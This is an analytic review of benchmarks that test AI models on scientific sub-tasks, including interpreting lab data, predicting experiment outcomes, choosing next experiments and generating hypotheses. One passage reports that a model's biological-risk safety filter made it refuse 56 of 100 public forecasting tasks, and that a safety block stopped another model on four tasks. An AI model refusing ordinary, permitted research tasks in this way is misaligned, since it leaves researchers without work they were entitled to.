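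Although scores on LifeSciBench, the open-ended test, have sometimes stalled, they rose by more than nine points between GPT-5.5 and Sol, so the gap has not grown steadily.

First Proof also doesn't fit the argument well. No program could check its proofs, and a room of experts took two days to referee them, yet one system solved more than half of the problems. A program can check every answer on the original CritPt, but the best model still fails nearly two-thirds of the challenges. First Proof's questions specify exactly what to prove, and a complete problem statement seems to matter at least as much as an answer that is easy to check.

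The scoring rules make the contrast look sharper than it is. LifeSciBench gives partial credit, but Terminal-Bench-Science gives credit only when every test passes. If each of its tasks had five independent steps, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 74% to 92% would be enough to lift the agent's score from 22% to about 65%. That improvement may well be larger than any on LifeSciBench, but it is much smaller than the headline scores suggest.

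## Interpreting experiments and choosing the next one

Records from real laboratories contain smudged gels, failed controls and unexpected results, unlike the simulated data in GeneBench-Pro. Several groups have used such records, or recently published experiments, to test whether models can read a raw result, predict how an experiment will turn out, and decide what to do next. Current models read results fairly well and predict outcomes somewhat better than chance, but they seldom design the experiment the laboratory ran next.

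### Reading raw results

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where people experiment on biological samples. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that older tests use figures selected for scientific papers, and that these figures may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, made the tasks from real experiments, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. An agent receives gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images or instrument readings. It has to read them, spot errors, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

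With reasoning effort set to "xhigh", GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. The standard error of an average over 100 tasks is at most 5 points, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. On LifeSciBench, where models did worse on tasks with attached files, Astra scored barely higher than Sol. If reading raw material were the main obstacle there, Astra should have gained more, although reading a spreadsheet or a paper differs from reading a photograph of a plate.

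In one failure, Astra misread the results of colony PCR, a quick way to check whether bacteria have taken up a piece of DNA. A biologist copies the DNA around the insertion site in several colonies and runs the copies on a gel, where shorter pieces travel further. The resulting bands show which colonies carry the right DNA. Astra saw two patterns of bands but mixed up what they meant, so it chose the wrong colony. A biologist who trusted it would grow the wrong bacteria and might not notice for days.

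In another task, Astra's count of the colonies on a plate was about 12% too high. It had missed real colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. A 12% error often matters little, because colony counts vary randomly by roughly their square root, which is 10% for a plate of 100. But on another plate the mistakes might not cancel out. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI does not take the higher score to mean that Astra's judgement is reliable in a laboratory.

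### From numbers to claims

A model can read every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, sort questions about data by the kind of claim the answer supports. They tested 15 models, and GPT-5.4 did best when it had to produce the answer itself. Its scores, with 400 questions of each kind, were:

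| Kind of question | What the model has to do | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Summarize the measurements | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | Use a sample to judge a wider claim | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Exploratory | Find patterns that suggest a hypothesis | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Causal | Estimate what an intervention changes | 52.8% | 40.8% |
| Mechanistic | Explain the process behind an outcome | 47.0% | 83.0% |
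| Predictive | Estimate unknown values | 34.5% | 58.3% |

GPT-5.4 could usually recognize the right mechanism but produced it less than half the time. On causal and exploratory questions, it did worse when it was given answer options. Shi and colleagues think options can lead a model to choose whatever looks plausible instead of doing the analysis.

The researchers also looked for the first faulty step in each wrong answer. Stronger models seldom misunderstood the question or chose the wrong variables, but they still picked unsuitable methods, misjudged how variables were related, and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. In biology, the usual error was applying a general statistical method where the field has its own, according to 科技行者's *东南大学、华东师范与港科大等追问：AI科学家真的准备好了吗？* (2026), a summary of the study.

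The scores come from simulated data, and another result from the study suggests that they partly measure familiarity with the test. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on other questions from the same collection. Its score without answer options rose from 5.0% to as much as 55.3%, only 3 points below GPT-5.4. The model probably learned the answer format and the question templates, of which there are only 307 for thousands of questions, since such a small model is unlikely to have become a good analyst that quickly.

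### Predicting a result before seeing it

The best-known early test of prediction is BrainBench, from 2024. Test-takers see two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and choose which is real. Language models were right about 81% of the time and neuroscientists about 63%. This is easier than ordinary forecasting because there are only two results to choose from, and a model can also pick the version that fits better with the rest of the abstract.

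Models and people both do much worse when the question is less restricted. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts turned recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions. Each question describes an experiment, and the answer is its outcome, given as a number, a choice among options or a short description. This took the experts 7,380 hours, or about 18 hours per question. Models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and a separate group of experts answered about 20% correctly.

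The experts' one large advantage was knowing when they were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both the experts and the models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

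Suppose experts used only those two ratings. To average 20%, they would have to call about a fifth of the outcomes predictable, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. A laboratory could then act on the predictions for that fifth and run experiments to settle the rest. If a model had the same average score but its confidence didn't track its accuracy, the laboratory couldn't tell which predictions to act on.

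Models also had trouble working out which facts would help them. Their accuracy rose by about 3 points with background knowledge chosen by experts, but often fell when they wrote the background themselves.

### Eight hours and a graphics processor

BrainBench and SciPredict mostly test what a model can predict from what it learned in training. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents up to eight hours to search the web, install software and run simulations before they rank a set of experiments by measured outcome. In one task, the agent ranks 13 chemical reactions by yield, where the reactions differ only in which base the chemists added.

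The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the measured order. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. If an agent ranks five bases and puts the best one fourth but the others in the right order, it scores 1 − 6 × 12/120 = 0.4. A chemist who followed this ranking would start with the second-best base, which may be good enough, but would need four trials to find the best.

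On the 100 public tasks, thirteen combinations of model and settings averaged between 0.23 and 0.48. In a typical run, the agent ordered 64% of experiment pairs correctly (guessing would give 50%). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, but its provider's safety filter for biological risk made it refuse 56 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.43 at medium effort and 0.41 at maximum effort, although maximum effort typically took almost five times as long.

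These averages hide large differences between measurements. In one set of tasks, the agents ranked electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge in a battery. All thirteen configurations ranked them almost perfectly by conductivity, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. When they ranked the same kind of liquid by the range of voltages it could withstand, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07. Battery researchers could probably use these agents to choose a conductive solvent, but guessing would work about as well for voltage.

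Tu and colleagues found that the configurations' rankings agreed much more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). One pattern they shared was a steady rise or fall in the outcome with a condition such as temperature. A quarter of the submitted rankings followed such a trend, compared with 11% of the measured ones. This comparison makes the agents look worse than they are, because the test makers had avoided experiments in which the trend held throughout. In an ordinary laboratory, extending the trend is often a good guess.

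The agents were also poor at predicting how well their rankings would score. In the 63 reports where an agent gave an expected score, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49. Agents that expected higher scores did hardly any better. As with SciPredict, a scientist couldn't use the model's stated confidence to pick out the good predictions.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

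A forecast means little if the result was already in the model's training data. SciPredict guards against this by using only papers published after 31 March 2025. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies a similar rule to questions about which of two AI methods works better. At least one method in each pair is newer than 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of its base model, GPT-4.1. This kind of protection expires as newer models are trained. The training data of a model trained in late 2026 may include every paper behind SciPredict, so a high score from it would prove much less than the same score from a model with older training data.

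Testing agents on studies published after their training cutoff doesn't prevent them from finding the results if they can search the web. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details from the tasks, kept the measurements on a separate system, and forbade agents from looking up the source study or using remembered results. They recorded searches but did not block them. In 110 of the 1,300 public runs, a tool returned something that identified the source study. Those runs scored about 0.05 higher than comparable ones, a borderline difference that could be due to chance and is too small to explain the overall results.

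The better safeguard is a set of 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments. Twelve of the thirteen configurations beat random ranking on these tasks, and most had similar averages on the public tasks. The agents can therefore predict some results that they could not have read.

Qwen3.8, which came last on the public tasks with 0.23, beat Astra on the private ones, averaging 0.39 against Astra's 0.30 at medium effort and 0.32 at maximum. Memory may have raised Astra's public score, but this is weak evidence for it, because the difference is well within what chance could produce on so few tasks and a safety block kept Astra from completing four of them.

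### Choosing the next experiment

A scientist who can predict results well must still decide which results are worth getting. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test whether AI agents can make such decisions, using 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They work at Gamow Labs, a company that produces data on AI and biological experiments. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision. The agent receives the records that existed at that point, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision. It must then commit to a next step, and its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the real decision.

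| Agent | Criteria passed | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

The agents were much better at saying what a measurement was than at choosing between courses of action. They passed 47% of the criteria that required identifying something and 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. On the 70 criteria about experiment design, Opus passed 9% and Astra 3%, while each passed nearly half of the remaining criteria. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

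Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents interpret but don't choose. This slightly understates Astra's performance, since it passed 52% of the 23 criteria about each task's core decision. Some of those decisions, such as which way of preparing DNA to adopt, require a choice but not a new experiment. Astra seems able to make many decisions when the alternatives are already in the records, but does much worse when it has to design an experiment itself.

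The evidence about design is also weaker than the 70 criteria suggest. The number of criteria in each category implies that about 13 of the 20 tasks asked for analysis, four for review and only three for a design. Criteria from the same task are related, as in FrontierScience, so an agent that starts from a different experiment than the laboratory did can fail several at once. Each agent tried each task only once, so the results don't show how often it would make the same choice again.

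Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers to produce more such tasks for AI developers, who have more reason to buy them if current models do badly. It reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers scores just as OpenAI's filter did for FrontierScience. The results may still be right, but a larger test from another group would help. Material for one exists, as Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a troubleshooting test that the software company Benchling built from thousands of real experiments.

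### What a one-sentence hint changed

Reilly and colleagues tested whether their hardest criteria were impossible to meet. They took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. Astra then made the same decision as the laboratory in all five cases.

| Task | Astra's score without the hint | With the hint |
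|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two drug-response experiments | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Finding transcripts that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing DNA motifs across data sets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing a way to prepare DNA | 35% | 40% |

In the drug-response task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them also strongly activates NF-κB, a protein that switches on many genes. The records don't show whether this activity causes the cell death or only accompanies it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. Astra received a hint to rank first the experiment that could "tell a cause from a bystander".

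A made-up calculation shows why that is good advice. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 50% chance that NF-κB causes the deaths. She could block NF-κB and see whether the cells survive. They survive 90% of the time if NF-κB is the cause and 10% of the time if it is not. If they survive, her estimate rises from 50% to 90%, and if they die, it falls to 10%. She could instead measure NF-κB activity again at more time points. If strong activity is 90% likely when NF-κB is the cause and 80% likely when it is not, then seeing it raises her estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, so she would learn little from that result.

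In the DNA task, an enzyme cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing, and the agent has to choose between conditions by reading a graph of the fragment sizes. All five agents chose a condition whose most common fragments were longer (238 DNA letters, compared with 210). They ignored a broad shoulder on the graph, which came from DNA that the enzyme had failed to cut properly. After a hint to judge the whole distribution of sizes, Astra chose the laboratory's condition, but its score rose by only 5 points and it still missed most of what the rubric required.

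Reilly and colleagues say that the hints "add no biology" and that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right for these five tasks. Astra tried each hinted task only once, but luck is unlikely to explain five successes on decisions that every agent had previously got wrong. The hints do provide useful information, though, because whoever wrote them knew which consideration had settled each decision. Identifying that consideration is a large part of choosing an experiment, and Astra failed to do it without a hint.

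Hints could also work because models are suggestible. A simple control would be to add an equally confident sentence that points to the wrong choice. If Astra followed only the good hints, it would be using its knowledge of biology, but if it also followed the bad ones, the experiment would mostly show that it does what it is told. Another useful test would be to add the same general advice to every task, such as a reminder to look for the experiment that could prove a hypothesis wrong, since a scientist can give such advice without knowing the answer.

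### Was the laboratory right?

LabBench treats the laboratory's decision as the correct one, but the scientists may have picked an experiment because they already had the reagents or because a colleague knew the method. An agent that proposed a more informative experiment would then lose points. Joy Jiao of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that a request for the optimal experiment has "no right answer" and that proposed answers are very hard to verify.

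The objection is weak for the DNA task, because anyone can see the poorly cut DNA on the graph. It is stronger for the drug-response task, where four agents proposed the right experiment but put it second. The scientist would learn more from blocking NF-κB, but if that took three weeks and the other experiment took a day, she might sensibly do the quick one first. If she could run both at once, the order would hardly matter.

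This is awkward for LabBench, because agents did worst on design and order, where it is hardest to argue that a laboratory's choice is the only good one. Overall, every agent failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. The agents may share a weakness, or the criteria may reflect one laboratory's preferences. The experiments of Tu and colleagues give some support to a shared weakness, because their agents also made similar mistakes even though the correct order came from measurements rather than preferences.

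Hints that stated a general principle were enough to lead Astra to the laboratories' decisions, which is further evidence that those decisions were not arbitrary. But Reilly and colleagues report hints for only five decisions, and a principle can justify one choice without ruling out others.

Scientists from other laboratories could make the same 20 decisions from the same records. If most of them chose the experiment that the original laboratory chose, an agent that chose something else would probably be wrong. If they disagreed with one another, the rubric should accept several answers.

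A simulation avoids the problem differently, by showing what each possible experiment would have found. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) let a language model run one experiment after another on simulations of biological systems and analyse the results. Test makers could use such a system to compare the experiment a language model chose with the ones it didn't choose. But simulated cells, like GeneBench-Pro's simulated data, lack the surprises of real ones, and connecting language models to real laboratory equipment makes every experiment slower and more expensive.

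## Generating hypotheses and research ideas

LabBench and FrontierScience both test work that comes after someone has decided what to investigate. Coming up with the idea is also a research sub-task, and it is unusually hard to grade. A good hypothesis is plausible, new and fruitful, meaning that it leads to worthwhile results. An expert can judge plausibility by reading a proposal, but judging novelty requires knowledge of a literature that nobody has read in full, and judging fruitfulness usually takes months of work on the idea.

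Some researchers ask experts to rate ideas without telling them where each one came from. Others check whether a model can arrive at an idea that scientists later published, or test the model's hypotheses in a laboratory.

### Ratings before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known blind comparison of human and AI research ideas. In the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing each proposed a new way of prompting language models, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched each proposal with one on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. A group of 79 researchers reviewed the proposals on a ten-point scale.

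The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility (6.61 against 6.34), but this could easily be due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty and excitement, and hardly at all with their scores for feasibility.

The researchers probably have better ideas than the ones they submitted. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted those it ranked highest, so the study compared people's average ideas with the agent's top-ranked ones.

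The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed with that sorting 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of finished conference papers reach 66% to 72%.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ratings predicted the quality of the finished research. In the study, 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Each was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and didn't know whether a person or the agent had written it. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours' work, each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers.

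| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each, but with only 43 projects the difference is not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it is only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

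Some of the change may be due to chance. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas that people carried out had scored 4.8, compared with an average of 5.1 for all human ideas. If the first reviewers had overrated these AI ideas and underrated these human ones, new reviewers would have cut the AI lead by up to 0.8 points even if no one had carried out the ideas. The human ideas gained 1.8 points on the AI ideas, so most of the change needs another explanation.

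The reviewers' comments suggest why proposals and finished papers were judged differently. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method improved results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

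Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and prompting is a narrow field, so these scores are a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. The warning about ratings probably still holds, since the reviewers' optimism came from having no results to look at.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with newer models. The team took the central puzzle from researchers' own preprints, had 26 models propose hypotheses about it, and asked those researchers to rate five of them. The team obtained usable ratings from 5,259 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists knew they were rating only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether people or models have better ideas.

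In the survey, how likely a hypothesis seemed to be true affected scientists' willingness to spend their own time on it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers scored other people's ideas and mostly rewarded novelty. An AI system tuned to impress reviewers could therefore produce ideas that few scientists want to work on.

### Recovering ideas that scientists have published

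A rediscovery test gives a model what a paper's authors could have read before they wrote it, and checks whether the model arrives at the same idea. According to *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026), earlier tests such as ResearchBench, which covers twelve disciplines, supply background and sources of inspiration taken from the target paper. *Reconstruction* supplies only the titles and abstracts of earlier work that the target paper cites. The model writes five hypotheses, and a different model judges whether each one matches the target paper. The match rate is the share of hypotheses that match, so a model that gets the idea in exactly one of its five hypotheses for every paper scores 20%.

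On 643 papers in machine learning and five other fields, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average match rate, 13.3%, and Qwen3.7-Max the lowest, 5.9%. A team of the four best models reached 36.0%. Each model wrote five hypotheses, then they criticized one another's and held a tournament to choose the final five.

A scientist would notice less of a difference, because the team had at least one match on 57% of the papers, compared with 55% for the best single models. The team gained mostly by submitting several matching hypotheses for the same paper. These must be fairly similar, since they all match one idea, so someone who wanted five different suggestions would gain little from using the team.

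Memory doesn't explain most of the matches. The team's match rate was still 31.1% on the 236 papers that became public after 22 March 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models, though Chen and colleagues had to estimate some of the cutoffs. The reference list helps more, because the authors chose those papers when they already knew their idea, and a researcher looking for an idea has no such list.

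The largest drawback is that a true but different hypothesis counts as a miss. If the target were the maleimide plastic paper, a model might use the same references to propose another ring that attracts electrons and keeps the chain flat. That plastic might conduct better than the one in the paper, but a judge would probably still answer "no match". Chen and colleagues also haven't yet compared the judges' decisions with people's, and Claude and GPT judges were more lenient than the others.

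Scoring methods also affect results in other tests of this kind. *Before the Action* (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases with hidden hypotheses, and the models' ranking depended on whether judges compared answers in pairs or scored them with a rubric.

### Comparing models with a whole field

Comparing a model's proposals with everything a field later publishes reduces the risk of marking down good ideas for differing from the expected answer. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

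A judge model checks whether a paper and a proposal have the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers match another human paper on a feature, that feature's weight is −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share their problem with another paper and 4% share their approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6.

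That 4% shows how misleading a raw match rate can be, since 96% of the human papers would also "miss" on approach. Zhong and colleagues therefore compare the models with the level that human papers reach among themselves. On average, the models reached 18% of it. This table shows the shares of 2026 papers in machine learning systems that found a match, when each agent started with an assigned topic:

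| Matched against | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The comparison favours the human papers, because there were 5,188 of them and only 300 proposals in each set. But when Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the models still fell well short.

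Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that the field had overlooked. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average overall score was 39 for proposals that matched a paper, 38 for those that didn't, and about 50 for the papers. Unmatched proposals scored lower than matched ones on expected success (47 against 54). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The ratings only partly support this, because the two groups of proposals have nearly the same overall scores.

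Another of their results casts doubt on matching as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, and it received the highest rating, 46.9. Each rating is based on only 16 proposals, but the gap is large. Vague proposals may match more easily, or good ideas may often be ones that nobody else is pursuing.

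The comparison with human papers also has problems. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding worked poorly, although they also suspected 39% of the papers. The papers describe projects that had gone well enough to be written up, so reviewers had good reason to expect them to succeed. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models might do better.

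### Two systems whose hypotheses reached the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist consists of several agents running the company's Gemini models. A scientist states a goal, and the agents write hypotheses, criticize them, rank them in a tournament and revise the best ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes three biomedical tests, all of which involved experts.

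For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system proposed existing drugs and drug combinations. Several killed leukaemia cells selectively at concentrations that doctors could use. For liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, it proposed new treatment targets, and acting on them reduced scarring in small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue. In the remaining test, it had to explain how certain pieces of DNA ended up in many species of bacteria. It proposed that these pieces use tails from different phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to enter new hosts. The researchers who set the question had already discovered this but had not published it.

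*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that experts guided the leukaemia work and decided which experiments came first, and that cell-line results do not show that a drug helps patients. The experts' involvement also makes it hard to estimate the system's own success rate, because if they rejected weak proposals, the results measure the system and the experts together.

FutureHouse's Robin leaves people less to decide. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system read 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease. Its top-ranked idea was to help cells behind the retina swallow debris. After reading about 400 more papers, it proposed and ranked 30 drugs that might do this.

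The researchers tested Robin's five top-ranked candidates. They replaced the material Robin had specified for the cells to swallow with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. One of the five, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and suggested more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

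Robin's analysis found that cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a human analysis found 1.75 times as much. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts differ in which cells they include and that this can change the result, but a fourfold difference is too large to ignore. Both analyses suggest that the drug works in this assay. They don't show that it treats the disease, although the paper's abstract says that Robin identified "a novel treatment".

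Knowing how often other drugs pass the same test would also help. *When AI Does Science* (2025) similarly compared the claims of Kosmos, another AI scientist, with simple null models. For Robin, the researchers could test 15 drugs that a specialist picked in an afternoon and 15 more chosen at random. If several did as well as ripasudil, Robin's reasoning would deserve less of the credit.

By August 2026 there were more such successes but still little systematic evidence. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but she calls the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

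### Were the ideas new?

Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form. They also report that Robin's search found a paper in which Y-27632 helped human retinal cells engulf more material. The main effect was therefore already in the literature. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, Robin contributed the link to the dry form and later the choice of a drug that doctors already use in the eye.

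Robin's work here could fairly be called a good literature search. Drug repurposing often consists of making links like this one, which can take people a long time. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists knew how it acted by 2010 but took another ten years to find that it protects hearing, even though the protection follows from that action. Robin's idea was new in the way that many useful ideas in medicine are, though this is a smaller achievement than discovering a mechanism.

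Co-Scientist's answer about bacterial DNA has the opposite problem. The result was unpublished, so the system couldn't have read it, but the researchers already knew the answer when they wrote the question. Knowing the answer can lead people to write a question that narrows the search considerably, even unintentionally. The system could also search the web, so it had access to earlier work on the same pieces of DNA. The test shows that the system could get from the question and this earlier work to the right explanation, but not that it would have chosen to ask the question itself.

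If experts need this much detail to decide whether one idea is new, a quick score is unlikely to be reliable. Bao and colleagues tested many automatic measures of novelty on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The measures, which included unusual word sequences, distance in meaning from earlier text, and scores from judge models, all performed close to chance. Judge models did somewhat better when they compared the two hypotheses directly, but their choices changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

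Judge models also favoured AI ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' hypotheses 6.7 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own 4.4. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. This suggests that experts judge novelty with some consistency that other judges fail to capture.

Checking an idea against retrieved papers seems more promising. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a system that compares each idea with the ten most relevant papers. The system agreed with experts 81% of the time, but the test had only 32 ideas, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 67% and 95%.

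Even expert ratings of novelty seem to reflect other qualities. In the execution study, the AI ideas' novelty score fell by a point, although their methods hadn't changed. Reviewers may have found a method less original once they knew it didn't work well, or the first reviewers may have overrated unfamiliar wording.

Rediscovery tests can penalize novelty. In *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), an AI panel labelled hypotheses as new or as already covered by existing papers. The covered ones were more likely to match a later paper, possibly because busy fields keep producing papers on similar questions. A model could therefore improve its match rate by proposing ideas on already popular topics.

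### Can it be done, and will it work?

Researchers use "feasible" to mean either that an idea is easy to carry out or that it is likely to work. The AI ideas in the execution study were mostly easy to carry out but still failed. Of the 66 people who signed up to carry out an idea, 43 finished. Only one stopped because the idea was too vague, and the other dropouts left for personal reasons. Those who finished made about as many changes to AI ideas as to human ones.

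AI ideas did need more cutting down in how their results would be evaluated. Six called for experts or native speakers to judge a model's output, which would have taken too long, so the participants used automatic scoring instead. One of the six had impressed the first reviewers partly because it included work with native speakers. Removing all six from the analysis didn't change the main result.

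The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* also rated proposals below the human papers, by 12 points on feasibility and by 20 on expected success. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in tests that use automatic scores. In one, many models scored above 0.6 for novelty and below 0.5 for feasibility. In another, HindSight, judge models overvalued novel-sounding ideas that did not lead to influential papers.

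The laboratory projects avoided much of this difficulty through their choice of problem. Robin proposed existing drugs for an assay that the researchers could run, so a failed candidate was a small loss. The same approach would be much riskier for an idea that needs a new instrument or a three-year study.

### How often the ideas repeat

A model can write thousands of ideas in a day, which helps only if they differ. Of the 4,000 ideas per topic in the first study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the model generated more.

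Newer models seem to produce more varied hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses about the same paper clustered together when they came from models without a reasoning step, while those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' own. But the *IdeaTaste* agents repeated themselves a great deal when they could choose any topic in a field. Qwen3.8-27B scored 32% for diversity of ideas in machine learning systems, compared with 85% for the human papers. Giving each agent a topic raised Qwen's score to 74%, so a scientist can get more variety by asking narrower questions.

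Narrower questions may not help models predict that an expected effect is absent. Such predictions can save other scientists years of work on an effect that doesn't exist. Human authors made them in 0.8% of the papers that Bao and colleagues studied, but every model made them much less often. In 91% of the cases where a paper's authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction or access to the web didn't eliminate the difference. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this tendency from journals, which seldom publish negative results.

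## Reproducing papers and completing whole projects

A mistake in one step of a project can spoil the next, and tests of single sub-tasks don't measure this effect. Several groups have therefore tested agents on whole projects, most often by having them reproduce a published paper.

### How errors add up

Suppose a project has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the project with probability pⁿ.

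| Number of steps | 90% right at each step | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes about 35% of ten-step projects. At 99%, it completes about 90%, so a small gain on tests of single sub-tasks can greatly increase the share of projects an agent completes.

Agents can also check their own work. If an agent notices a failed step with probability d and then tries once more, its chance of getting the step right rises to

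q = p + (1 − p) · d · p.

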